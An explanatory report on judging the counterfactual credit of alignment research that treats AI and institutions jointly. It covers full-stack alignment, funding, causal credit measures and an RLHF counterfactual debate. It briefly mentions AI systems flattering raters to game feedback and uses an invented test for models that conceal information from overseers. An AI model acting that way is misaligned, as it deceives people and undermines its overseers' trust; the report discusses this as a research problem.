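# Judging whether an alignment result needed a joint study of institutions and AI

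## Agendas that join institutions and AI, and the question a funder asks of them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train their systems on a stand-in. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. A capable system can score well on such a stand-in without doing what people want, for instance by flattering the people who do the scoring.

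Founders and legislators face a similar problem. The founder of a company wants to create a particular product, but she cannot make every employee want the same thing. She writes a mission statement, sets rules for pay and promotion, and hopes that employees responding to those rules will together build the product. If the rules reward quarterly sales, employees may well pursue those sales and never build it. Legislators who set up property rights or courts likewise cannot dictate each transaction, so they shape the conditions under which people transact. To treat a firm, a market or a state as something to be aligned is to study it as a system with its own dynamics, whose rules people can change and whose behaviour may drift from the purpose of those rules.

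Most alignment researchers leave institutions to economists, lawyers and political scientists. A few hold that alignment problems in AI and in institutions share a structure and that researchers should study them together. This report calls that working assumption the joint framing. AI-only research studies only AI systems, though it often uses tools from social science. A borrowed tool is one that an AI researcher applies without assuming any shared structure, such as a theorem about contracts or voting. When a group working under the joint framing credits the framing for a result, its funder has to judge whether AI-only research, perhaps with a borrowed tool, would have produced the same result.

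### Which difficulties AI shares with institutions

The alignment researcher Alex Flint asked which difficulties in aligning AI also occur in governments, economies and companies, and which are unique to AI. The joint framing depends on the answer to this question.

Flint went through the candidate differences between institutions and AI one at a time, and several that look peculiar to AI turned out to be matters of degree. An AI system could act faster than its overseers can think, whereas a human institution moves at roughly the pace of the people in it, so a company rarely escapes its founder's control overnight. But a firm can also grow too fast for its founder to notice that the original target was wrong. An AI system might rewrite itself, and legislators could in principle use the amendment procedure in the United States constitution to change that same procedure. Engineers can design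 an AI system before it runs, and a founder can likewise settle the legal structure and reporting lines before she hires anyone, though she has no say over how her employees' minds work.

One candidate difference that held up better was that a person and an AI system may not share most of their concepts, whereas two colleagues still do even when they misread an instruction. Flint thought this could quite possibly be the central difference. He concluded overall that AI alignment differs mainly in the precision it demands. Engineers may need a worked-out theory of what an agent is or what knowledge is to build a safe AI system, while people can write decent economic regulation without one.

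That answer makes the joint framing harder to defend. If institutions and AI differ only in degree, lessons from institutions could still apply to AI. But if the remaining difference is precision, lessons from management or law may be too rough for an AI engineer to use.

### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 32 authors, gives the fullest statement of the joint framing. It argues that aligning AI systems one at a time cannot secure good outcomes for society, because a system may do exactly what its operator intends and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. It therefore proposes aligning AI systems and the surrounding institutions at the same time. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, the wider group behind the programme, argues in its research plan that a repair at a single layer of society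 will not last, because misalignment at one layer creates pressure on the others.

The running example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommender system turns that into engagement figures, the company turns engagement into daily active users, and the market turns users into quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what the person cares about. Edelman and colleagues add two further causes of failure. Collective goals can be hard to express, as when test scores crowd out discussion of what schools are for, and democratic correction takes years, while technology changes much faster.

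They argue that designers of AI and designers of institutions rely on the same two poor representations of value. The first is the preference ordering or utility function, which underlies both reinforcement learning from human feedback and the design of kidney exchanges and school-choice systems. A preference ordering records that someone chose A over B but not why, so an addict's choice and a considered one look alike. The second is plain text, such as the written principles that AI companies give their models. If a model is told to "be helpful" and someone requests the answers to a take-home exam, the text doesn't specify whether helping means supplying the answers or withholding them.

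They instead want "thick models of value", structured representations that constrain what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits a sentence's form but not its content. A model might admit only criteria that a person regards as part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" if wealth is only a means to some other end. It might require that a norm have roots in a community's actual practice, or that a value hold up across many people's standpoints. Or it might admit a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

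Edelman and colleagues then sketch five applications:

- AI assistants that look after a user's values. Asked about health, the assistant would find out whether the user cares about vitality or about longevity.
- Agents that understand social norms, such as a content moderator that can tell a slur from a minority's reclaimed use of the same word.
- Agents that negotiate by committing themselves to values, which would tell the other side how they will act in situations no contract foresaw.
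- Market intermediaries that bargain for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much the customers' lives improve.
- AI delegates that carry a structured model of their constituents' values and negotiate for them at machine speed, say over an infrastructure project that would displace thousands of people.

Edelman and colleagues write in the abstract that they "demonstrate" the approach in these areas, which is too strong a word. The five descriptions are mostly in the conditional, and each ends in a list of open research questions. Some of these are basic, such as whether anyone can tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation, or whether deliberating agents can keep their democratic legitimacy when they act too fast for people to oversee them. In their table comparing the three approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing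 implementations". Their most developed example is earlier work on moral graph elicitation, which collects values through interviews with a language model.

Three of the five applications concern individual AI agents, and someone with no interest in reforming markets or parliaments could pursue all three. The properly joint claim, which is narrower and more ambitious, is that one representation of values can serve the assistant, the company and the regulator, so that information isn't lost as it passes between them. Some of the supporting examples also came from outside the programme. Edelman and colleagues write that a line of work on fine-tuning models to treat self and other alike "can be read as" an instance of their approach. That is a fair comparison of the ideas, but it is no evidence that the framing led to the work.

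Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, groups full-stack alignment with the researchers Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit, Emmett Shear and his organisation Softmax, and the AI Objectives Institute. In the entry's theory of change, researchers model the processes above and below the level of the single AI system, including cultures, which behave a little like agents, and markets, which behave a little like intelligences. This work turns alignment into a mature science fit for managing the transition to a civilisation with artificial general intelligence. The entry puts the effort at 5 to 10 full-time equivalents and lists seven outputs, including a fourteen-author article on collective cooperative intelligence and a recorded conversation with Shear.

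A second entry, Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, estimates another 5 full-time equivalents, but it also lists Full Stack Alignment, so adding the two figures would probably count some people twice. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the announcement by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the small nonprofit that coordinates the programme, mentions more than 30 researchers. The numbers are compatible if most of the 30 spend only a small part of their time on it. Either way, the field is tiny, and a handful of people changing jobs could double or halve it.

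### How much structure is shared

Among those who think AI and institutions have a structure in common, there is no agreement on what the structure is.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, makes the boldest claim, calling the analogy between AI alignment and political economy "exact". Chai compares training by human feedback to a city without property rights, where order depends on a policeman at every transaction. The alternative is to divide an AI system into modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) that compete for computing resources under fixed rules. Clear boundaries between modules serve as property rights, letting an overseer trace a failure to its source and penalise the module responsible. Aligned behaviour should then be each module's most advantageous strategy. The argument is conceptual and has a serious gap. Competition rewards whatever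 the designer measures as performance, so the problem of using an imperfect stand-in for the real goal recurs inside the system. Chai also applies ideas from Ronald Coase and other economists to AI design but offers regulators and managers little in return.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues more cautiously that AI misalignment is a special case of coordination problems among agents with different goals and information. He models it on the principal-agent problem, economists' term for what can go wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Misalignment can arise along three axes: the objective may be wrong, the principal may be unable to observe or verify what the agent does, or the people with a stake in the outcome may want different things. Progress on one axis does not guarantee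 progress on another. For example, a transparent system with a well-specified objective can still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance, which engineering alone cannot settle.

LaCroix also notes a difference between employees and AI systems. Employees have their own goals, which can conflict with their employer's. In the idealised economic model, that conflict alone is harmless, because a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent act in the principal's interest. According to LaCroix, an AI system has no inherent goals, only the objective its developers program. But since nobody can specify an objective completely, a faulty objective can be enough to cause misalignment by itself.

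The Full Stack Alignment Task Force would object to both papers on different grounds. In its plan, it calls microeconomics, game theory and social choice theory inadequate for these problems because they model people as bundles of preferences. Chai and LaCroix build on that economics. So two results may both be presented as findings about shared structure yet have almost no theory in common, and evidence for one need not support the other.

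The view at the far end of the range is that the likeness between institutions and AI is only an analogy. It may help explain alignment to newcomers or occasionally suggest an idea, but it is not enough to base a research programme on. LaCroix's point about inherent goals and Flint's about precision give this view some support. Someone who holds it can still use economics freely. LaCroix himself lists AI methods that rest on the principal-agent framework, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to infer the goals of the person it assists. A researcher can work on such a method without holding any particular view of firms or states. The presence of economics in a paper is therefore weak evidence that the joint framing contributed to the result.

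### Who pays for joint work

The funder with the clearest public record here is Jaan Tallinn, who gives on the advice of evaluators convened by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) contain these amounts for groups close to the joint framing:

| Group | 2024 round | 2025 round |
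|---|---|---|
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $145,000 | $149,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (Kulveit's) | $64,000 | $706,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | not listed |

All of these are recommendations for general support, and the fund warns that some may never become grants. The $706,000 includes a matching pledge of $306,000, which depends on outside donors. Counted in full, the recommendations for the three groups make up about 4% of the money recommended in 2024 and 2.5% in 2025. However, it is hard to decide which groups to count. PIBBSS, an organisation whose full name refers to intelligent behaviour in "biological and social systems", received a recommendation of $1,014,000 in 2025, nearly all of it as a matching pledge. Including it would more than double the 2025 total for these groups.

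Support for these groups came mostly from a few evaluators, so a new funder should not read the totals as the settled opinion of the field. In both rounds the fund ran a Main Track with six evaluators and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. The Main Track recommended $17,000 of the roughly $1.6 million in the table, and the smaller tracks account for most of the rest.

Britain's closest equivalent is a strand of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA offered £3.4 million to teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences to work on fitting the programme's technology into society. It later funded six teams, within a programme worth £59 million. It is debatable whether this is joint work, because teams can study how a safety technology fits with the law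 without assuming that law and AI share a structure.

AI-only research has more funding than the joint agendas. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, has raised £27 million and announced its first 60 awards. OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million, says the portfolio includes economic theory and game theory, with grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million. The project therefore already funds work that borrows tools from other fields, on a scale the joint agendas cannot match. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, by the count in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

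### Counterfactual credit and the actual choice

Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the joint framing. There are several ways to quantify it, but it is easy to confuse with other virtues a result may have.

Suppose a group that studies how regulators lose track of the firms they regulate devises a test for AI systems that conceal information from their overseers. The test works, is inexpensive to run and carefully documented, and appears eight months before anything like it. These merits don't settle how much credit the joint study of institutions and AI deserves. If an AI laboratory with no interest in regulators was already building the same test, the joint framing made it available eight months sooner and perhaps did nothing more. Now suppose instead that the test is clumsy and raises many false alarms, but nobody else would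 have thought of it for a decade. The result could depend entirely on the joint framing and still not be worth much.

A funder needs to know how valuable a result is and how much of that value depended on the framing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators already estimate the marginal utility of giving to each organisation, but that estimate covers the whole group, including its people. A talented team might have done equally good work without thinking about institutions, in which case the grant was worthwhile but the framing added nothing to the result.

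The relevant comparison for a funder is between a joint agenda and AI-only research, since a funder who turns down the first will normally spend the same sum on the second. In 2025 the fund recommended $149,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute and, in the same round, $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on the mathematical theory of AI agents. The real decision is roughly between grants like these. The joint field's small size counts somewhat in its favour, because another grant there is less likely to duplicate work that someone else is funding. But the field may also be small because able people looked and found little to do.

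AI-only grants deserve the same suspicion, because much of the work they fund would also have been done without them. In an invented example, a $150,000 grant to a joint group produces work worth 10 on some scale the funder cares about, but AI-only researchers would soon have produced 8 of that anyway. The same grant to an AI-only group produces work worth 6, of which 3 would have been produced anyway. The joint grant produces more but adds only 2, while the AI-only grant adds 3. If AI-only researchers would have produced only 4 of the joint group's 10, the joint grant would add 6, twice as much as the AI-only grant.

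## Stating the claim and choosing a measure of credit

When a group tells a funder "our agenda produced this", the funder has little to check. The group did the work with the agenda in mind, but whether the result needed the agenda depends on what would have happened without it. The group has to describe that alternative before anyone can argue about it.

A testable claim has four parts: the result, the ingredient that the result supposedly needed, the alternative world without that ingredient, and the difference between that world and the real one. Take again the invented test for AI systems that conceal information from their overseers, which came from a group studying how regulators lose track of firms. The group might put its claim like this:

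*If we had not assumed that regulators and AI overseers face the same problem, and had spent the same grant on AI-only research, nobody would have published a test that catches 80% of deliberate concealments, at a price developers will pay, before the end of 2028.*

A sceptic can now point to the part she disputes. She may think a rival would have published by 2027, or that the group would have come up with the same test without thinking about regulators.

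Whether an ingredient counts as necessary depends heavily on how specifically the group describes the result. If the result is this exact paper, with these examples, every ingredient was necessary because no other team would have written it, but nothing was necessary for "a way of catching dishonest models", since many people are working on that. The most useful description is usually the one a user would give. For example, a developer who needs a concealment test cares about its hit rate and price, and would accept any substitute that matched them.

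The ingredient needs the same care, because a group can easily credit the framing for what a theorem or a good hire did.

| Ingredient | What the alternative world lacks | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Joint framing | The assumption that AI and institutions share a structure | The people, the money, and any tool they would have found anyway |
| Borrowed tool | The theorem, model or method from social science | The people, the money and the framing |
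| People | These particular researchers | The grant, which pays whoever else would have taken it |
| Money | The grant to this group | The researchers, in whatever work they would have found |

The rows can overlap. Suppose an economist joined the group only because the joint framing excited her, and would otherwise have stayed in tax policy. Removing the framing would then also remove her and everything she contributed. The group can fairly count her work towards the framing, but it should state that this is a claim about recruitment, since a fellowship for economists who want to work on AI might have brought her in just as well.

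The example uses the funder's alternative world, where the same money goes to AI-only research. A historian of ideas might prefer a world in which nobody had proposed the joint framing. That world is much harder to describe, because the framing may have influenced people far outside the group.

Without the joint study, the result might never have appeared, or it might have appeared later, in a worse version, or in a version that fewer people used. A group that means "later" should not write "never", because a single rival publication would refute only the stronger claim.

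*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a formal definition of causation in which one event causes another only relative to a model, which is a choice of variables plus equations for how they affect each other. People who share this definition can still disagree about causes because they have built different models. For example, nobody can conclude that smoking caused a lung cancer from a model with no variable for smoking. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, since it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. Likewise, if a funder's model leaves out an AI laboratory that was already working on the problem, she cannot conclude from it that the laboratory would have reached the result anyway.

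### The but-for test and the NESS test

Lawyers have a simple test for whether one thing caused another. Under the but-for test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it, a court asks whether the harm would have happened anyway without the defendant's act. A funder can turn it into an amount:

but-for credit = value with the ingredient − value without it

For the joint grant in the earlier example, that was 10 − 8 = 2. (Those numbers were invented, like all those below unless a source is named.)

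The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose the joint group and an AI laboratory publish equivalent concealment tests in the same week. If either had not published, the world would still have a concealment test, so each gets zero but-for credit even though both produced one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts in the Anglo-American tradition hold two culpable people liable when each does something that would have caused the harm by itself. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) concludes that the but-for test is a special case of a broader criterion and works only when there are no surplus causes.

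The broader criterion is the NESS test, short for a necessary element of a sufficient set. An event C caused an outcome E if three things hold:

- C belongs to some set of conditions that actually occurred.
- That set was enough to bring about E.
- The set without C would not have been enough.

The joint group's research, the models it used, and the venue that published it were together enough to make a concealment test publicly available. Without the research, the models and the venue would not have been enough. The laboratory's work is not part of this set of conditions, so it cannot stand in for the group's research. The group's work was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning the laboratory's work was too.

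*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) gives an example in which the substitute never acts. A trainee assassin is on his first mission, and his supervisor stands by to shoot the victim if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee fires, and the victim dies. The but-for test fails to count his shot as a cause, because the supervisor would have fired if he had not. The NESS test does count it, because his shot was enough to kill and nothing else that happened was. Under that test the supervisor is not a cause, because she never fired. An AI laboratory that had half finished its own concealment test, and shelved it when the joint group published, is in the same position as the supervisor.

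The laboratory may not really have been about to publish, since people tend to remember having been close. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues for what he calls the principle of presumption, which is roughly that nobody should treat one possible cause as preempted by another without independent evidence. In research, that evidence might be a dated draft or a funded plan with someone assigned to it. The principle also applies to the joint group. If its members had both the framing and a borrowed theorem available, and the theorem would have been enough, they need evidence before they can claim that the framing produced the result and the theorem played no part.

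The NESS test has its own weaknesses. Its central word, "sufficient", is hard to define in ordinary language, which Halpern gives as a reason to prefer formal models. The test is also yes-or-no and easy to pass. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, every voter counts as a cause of the victory, just as each of the six voters in the majority would in a 6–5 win.

Halpern describes a graded measure that he developed with Hana Chockler. The degree of responsibility of A for B is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before B depends on A in the but-for sense. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each supporter is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Two teams that would each have sufficed alone get 1/2 each, and ten such teams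 get 1/10 each. The degrees are not shares of a whole, since those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 vote add up to 6.

A funder rarely knows how many other teams could have produced the result. Halpern defines degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what a person knew or should have known, which accounts for this uncertainty. In his example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets bears full responsibility and the others none, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a funder who thought there was an even chance of one equally able rival would expect a degree of responsibility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

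All of this helps settle who caused a result, which matters more for prizes and the historical record than for grants. Wright and Puppe separate causation from a legal limit they call "no worse off". Under this limit, a defendant who caused an injury may still escape responsibility if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway, through something nobody is responsible for. They complain that people often confuse this limit with the but-for test of causation. A funder's question is much closer to the limit, because she can accept that the joint group caused the result and still ask whether the world is any better off than it would have been otherwise.

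When either of two teams would have been enough, giving each zero but-for credit is correct for the funder's decision about one team. Had she declined to fund one of them, she would have lost only some insurance against the other failing. She would go wrong only if she used the zeros to decide about both teams at once. If she cut both because each scored zero, she would lose the concealment test altogether. To decide about the pair, she has to work out the pair's joint but-for credit.

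### The probability of necessity

Nobody can rerun history, so a funder can at best estimate the probability that the framing passes the but-for test. This is called the probability of necessity, the probability that a result reached with the framing would not have been reached without it. It applies only to cases where a team used the framing and got the result.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can pin this number down. Suppose a funder assigns teams at random to work with or without the joint framing. Call the success rate p1 with the framing and p0 without it. When p1 is at least as large as p0, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

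(p1 − p0)/p1 ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p0)/p1

If p0 is larger than p1, the lower bound is zero. Tian and Pearl showed that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without adding data or assumptions.

With success rates of 30% and 20%, the lower bound is 0.1/0.3, or one third, and the upper bound is 1. Even a rather impressive experiment like this would leave a very wide range, because each team tries the problem once, under one condition, and no one sees what it would have done under the other.

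Suppose that, of 100 teams, 30 would succeed with the framing and 20 would succeed without it. If those 20 are all among the 30, the framing helped ten teams and harmed none, so one third of the 30 successes depended on it. If the 20 are entirely different teams, all 30 successes depended on the framing, but it also caused 20 teams to fail that would have succeeded without it. The trial data would look the same in both cases.

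So the answer equals one third only if the framing never hinders a team that would otherwise have succeeded. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for some poisons, but it is doubtful for research agendas. A team that spends half a year reading about regulatory capture has half a year less for experiments, and some teams would have needed that time to succeed, so one third is a lower bound.

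The bounds are tighter for results that are easy to reach. With rates of 90% and 80%, they are 1/9 and 2/9, and the funder can be confident that most of the successes would have happened anyway. The upper bound drops below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, so it doesn't narrow the range for hard problems.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a party legally responsible for a harm when exposure more than doubled the risk. Doubling the risk makes the lower bound exactly one half, so any larger increase meets the standard of "more probable than not". A rise from 20% to 30% falls short of doubling, though the true probability could still be well above one half.

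### When teams choose their own framing

Real teams choose their agendas, and those that choose to think about institutions probably differ from the rest. Tian and Pearl use a made-up lawsuit to show how much such differences can matter. A man chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the maker argues that the drug does little harm. The lower-bound formula gives only 12.5% as the minimum probability that the drug caused his death. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 of those who took the drug died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it.

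Tian and Pearl combine the two sets of data and find that the drug certainly killed him. In their figures, equal numbers of patients choose and avoid the drug, so those who avoid it and die make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients. The death rate in the trial when nobody gets the drug is also 14 in 1,000. This means that nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, since the terminally ill were avoiding it. Anyone who chose the drug and died must therefore have died because of it.

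The same thing can happen to a research agenda, in either direction. Suppose half of all teams choose the joint framing and 30% of those teams succeed, and a trial has shown that 20% of all teams would succeed if nobody used the framing.

- If the teams that choose AI-only research also succeed 30% of the time, the framing looks useless. But for the overall figure to be 20%, the teams that chose the framing must have had only a 10% chance without it. At least two thirds of their successes needed it.
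- If the teams that choose AI-only research succeed only 10% of the time, the framing looks splendid. But then the teams that chose it would have succeeded 30% of the time anyway. They are simply better teams, and the lower bound for the framing is zero.

In each case, a funder comparing the track records of joint and AI-only groups has only the first kind of number, which would lead the funder to the wrong conclusion.

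Knowing more about the teams can narrow the bounds. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, did this using measured background characteristics. Suppose that half the teams in the 30% against 20% trial include a trained economist. For these teams the framing raises success from 10% to 50%, and for the others it lowers success from 30% to 10%. The averages are still 30% with the framing and 20% without it. But the lower bound for a successful team is now two thirds instead of one third, because most of the successes with the framing came from teams that it helped a lot. The breakdown also shows that the framing hinders some teams.

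Two newer papers extend the method. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of what affects what can tighten the bounds. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves sharp bounds for causes and outcomes that take more than two values. The second extension suits research, where a result can be late or poor as well as present or absent. Even with these extensions, a funder has to guess p1 and p0 if no experiment has compared the two approaches, and the bounds can be no better than her guesses.

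### One team and the whole field

A probability of necessity from such a trial measures how likely it is that a given team would not have reached the result without the framing. The funder cares whether anyone would have reached it without the framing, and the two answers can be very different.

Suppose ten AI-only teams are working independently on the concealment problem, each with a 20% chance of solving it within the period that matters. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the field would get the result 89% of the time without the joint group. Even if the group could never have succeeded without the framing, the probability that the field needed the framing would be only 11%. If the group's own probability of necessity were one third, the field's would be about 4%.

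The number of rival teams matters, and an obscure problem may have few or none. With three teams at 20% each, the field still misses the result about half the time. Independence matters just as much, because AI-only teams read the same papers and may share the same blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI-only methods can't solve the problem, and that otherwise each team has an independent 40% chance of solving it. Each team's overall chance is still 20%, but the ten together now succeed only about half the time, because adding teams doesn't help if AI-only methods can't solve the problem.

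The case for the joint framing is strongest when credit is measured by field-level necessity. Supporters of the framing can argue that people who study only AI systems share a way of seeing the problem, so adding more of them does little good. To support this for a particular result, they would have to show that AI-only teams failed for a common reason and that the framing removed it. Field-level necessity would also be high for an obscure topic that nobody else was working on, but then the credit belongs to the choice of topic.

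### Shapley values

But-for credits for a joint result often don't add up to the value of the result. Suppose AI research alone would produce a result worth 60, institutional theory alone would produce nothing, and the two together produce a result worth 100. The AI research gets a but-for credit of 100, because all the value would be lost without it, and the institutional theory gets 40, because 60 would remain without it. The credits total 140, which is 40 more than the result is worth.

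The Shapley value is a rule that divides a joint product by averaging each contributor's addition over all orders of joining. With two contributors there are two orders:

| Order of joining | AI research adds | Institutional theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI research first | 60 | 40 |
| Institutional theory first | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 80 | 20 |

The shares now add up to 100. The same rule applies to n contributors, who can be ordered in n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways. Exact calculations soon become impractical as n grows, but a funder will seldom need to divide credit among more than four or five contributors.

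In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere argues that people who care about their impact should maximise their Shapley value instead of their but-for credit, partly because of the Shapley value's mathematical properties. The shares always sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, nobody gains by arranging to join last, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. Sempere says no other rule has all of these properties. He also gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Each gets no but-for credit, because the other would have invented it anyway, while the Shapley value gives each of them half.

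His other argument concerns coordination. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Project P needs both gifts and would produce 15 units of good. If they instead fund two separate projects worth 10 each, the total is 20. Sempere points out that each donor can claim a but-for credit of 15 for supporting P but only 10 for funding a separate project, so two donors chasing but-for credit will pick the worse option. The problem is that the donors haven't talked to each other, since but-for credit favors P only if each expects the other to give to it. If Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, her gift to P achieves nothing and she does better to fund the other one.

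Much of the debate that followed was about this point. The critics' main reply was that Shapley values give bad advice when other people's decisions are already settled. In the example with shares of 80 and 20, a funder might have to choose between supporting institutional theory and another project worth 30, knowing that the AI research will go ahead either way. Supporting the theory would add 40, so she should choose it. If she relies on its Shapley share of 20, she will pick the other project and the world will be 10 worse off. The share is lower than 40 because it averages in the case where the AI research doesn't happen, which she can rule out.

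The opposite error is also possible. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, four people can together save a hundred trapped miners. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people by yourself. An equal share of the rescue would credit you with 25 lives, yet you should obviously save the ten. Defenders of Shapley values reply that the calculation gives the right answer once it includes the fifth rescuer and the ten other lives. That may be true, but the calculation requires working out what every combination of people would achieve, whereas the but-for test requires only one comparison.

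Shapley values look better when several funders decide at the same time, but they are unreliable there too. Suppose three teams could each try for a result worth 8, at a cost of 2 per team, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. One attempt has an expected value of 4, two have 6, and three have 7. If every team assumes that the other two will go ahead, each expects to add 1 at a cost of 2, so all three withdraw. If they use Shapley values instead, each has an expected share of 7/3, which exceeds its cost, so all three proceed, even though the third attempt costs more than it adds. The best plan is for one or two teams to try. The teams can work that out by talking, and after that each team's but-for credit is a good guide. One defender of Shapley values eventually conceded that they were the wrong tool for choosing what to do, but objected that "model the counterfactual better"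 is easier advice to give than to follow.

Shapley shares pose another problem for a funder of joint research, because they depend on how she groups the contributors. Sempere shows this with an invented vaccination campaign. A charity that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies. In the research example, suppose the AI work came from two teams and nothing would have come of it without both. With three contributors, institutional theory adds its 40 only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders. Its share therefore falls from 20 to about 13, though the research is the same and its but-for credit is still 40.

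Shapley values are suited to dividing something that already exists, such as thanks, prize money or the authorship of a joint report. Contributors then need shares that add up, and they can agree beforehand on who counts as one party. A funder considering the next grant needs the but-for credit of that decision instead, because it is the only decision she controls and she must take most of the others as she expects to find them.

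### Credit as time gained

Most research results would have arrived sooner or later. If a funder allows enough time, nearly every but-for credit shrinks towards zero, and if she allows only a few weeks nearly every result looks indispensable. It is better to ask how much sooner the result came:

time gained = date without the ingredient − date with it

If the concealment test is worth 2 units a month to its users and the framing brought it forward by eight months, the framing gets credit for 16 units. If the later version would also have been worse, the credit also includes the lasting difference in quality. This is probably the best single measure for a funder, provided she applies it to the whole field rather than just one team.

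The later date is always uncertain, and she should use its average rather than the most likely case. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI-only researchers would have had the test six months later and a 10% chance that they would have needed ten years. The average delay is then more than 17 months, and 12 of those months come from the unlikely case. Measured rates of independent discovery can help estimate the likely case, but rarely the unlikely one.

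The argument over RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) shows how people use this measure and where they have trouble applying it. RLHF is AI-only research, but a dispute about the joint framing would have the same form. After 2017, researchers at OpenAI who were motivated by safety developed the method for language models. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained partly with RLHF, and its success set off a commercial race. Critics accused the safety researchers of helping to start it.

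One of the leaders of the early work replied that someone would certainly have done RLHF once it mattered commercially. Critics objected that the safety benefits would then have come anyway too, making the whole effort neutral at best. The answer was that the main effect of most science and engineering is to do something sooner, and in a cleaner form than a commercial team might have chosen. That seems right, but it also means that a group must use the same alternative world to judge benefits and harms. It can't claim that its good effects came years early while its bad effects would have happened regardless.

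The two sides then disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. The critics said that hardly any other laboratory had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. The exception was Anthropic, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI, so its system was weak evidence that outsiders would have built one. The defender said that the researcher whose team built ChatGPT would have built RLHF, or something equally good, anyway. A critic replied that this researcher also cared about safety and might have held back if asked.

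They also disagreed about substitutes for RLHF. The defender thought training on good example dialogues would have produced much the same product. The critics pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023 and which outsiders guessed had not gone through RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Nobody outside the company knew how it had trained the chatbot, so the example couldn't settle the disagreement.

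Putting the question in terms of time narrowed the disagreement. A critic first claimed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion in extra AI investment, which the defender called unreasonable. After agreeing on what counted as AI investment, they discussed how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. The defender guessed one to four weeks, and the critic eight to sixteen. These guesses still differ by a factor of four or more, and they concern a product launch in which RLHF was only one of several factors. But the two now disagreed about a quantity and could see which assumptions it depended on.

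The defender also offered what he considered the best argument against the value of his own head start. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of that follow-up work went poorly with the models of the time and began to work only with stronger ones, so researchers could have waited for RLHF and lost little. The same can happen with the concealment test. If it arrives eight months early, but models capable of deliberate concealment don't appear until six months after that, its users have gained two months.

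## Tracing how the result was reached

But-for credit, time gained and the probability of necessity all depend on a guess about what would have happened without the framing. A funder can improve that guess by finding out how the group reached its result.

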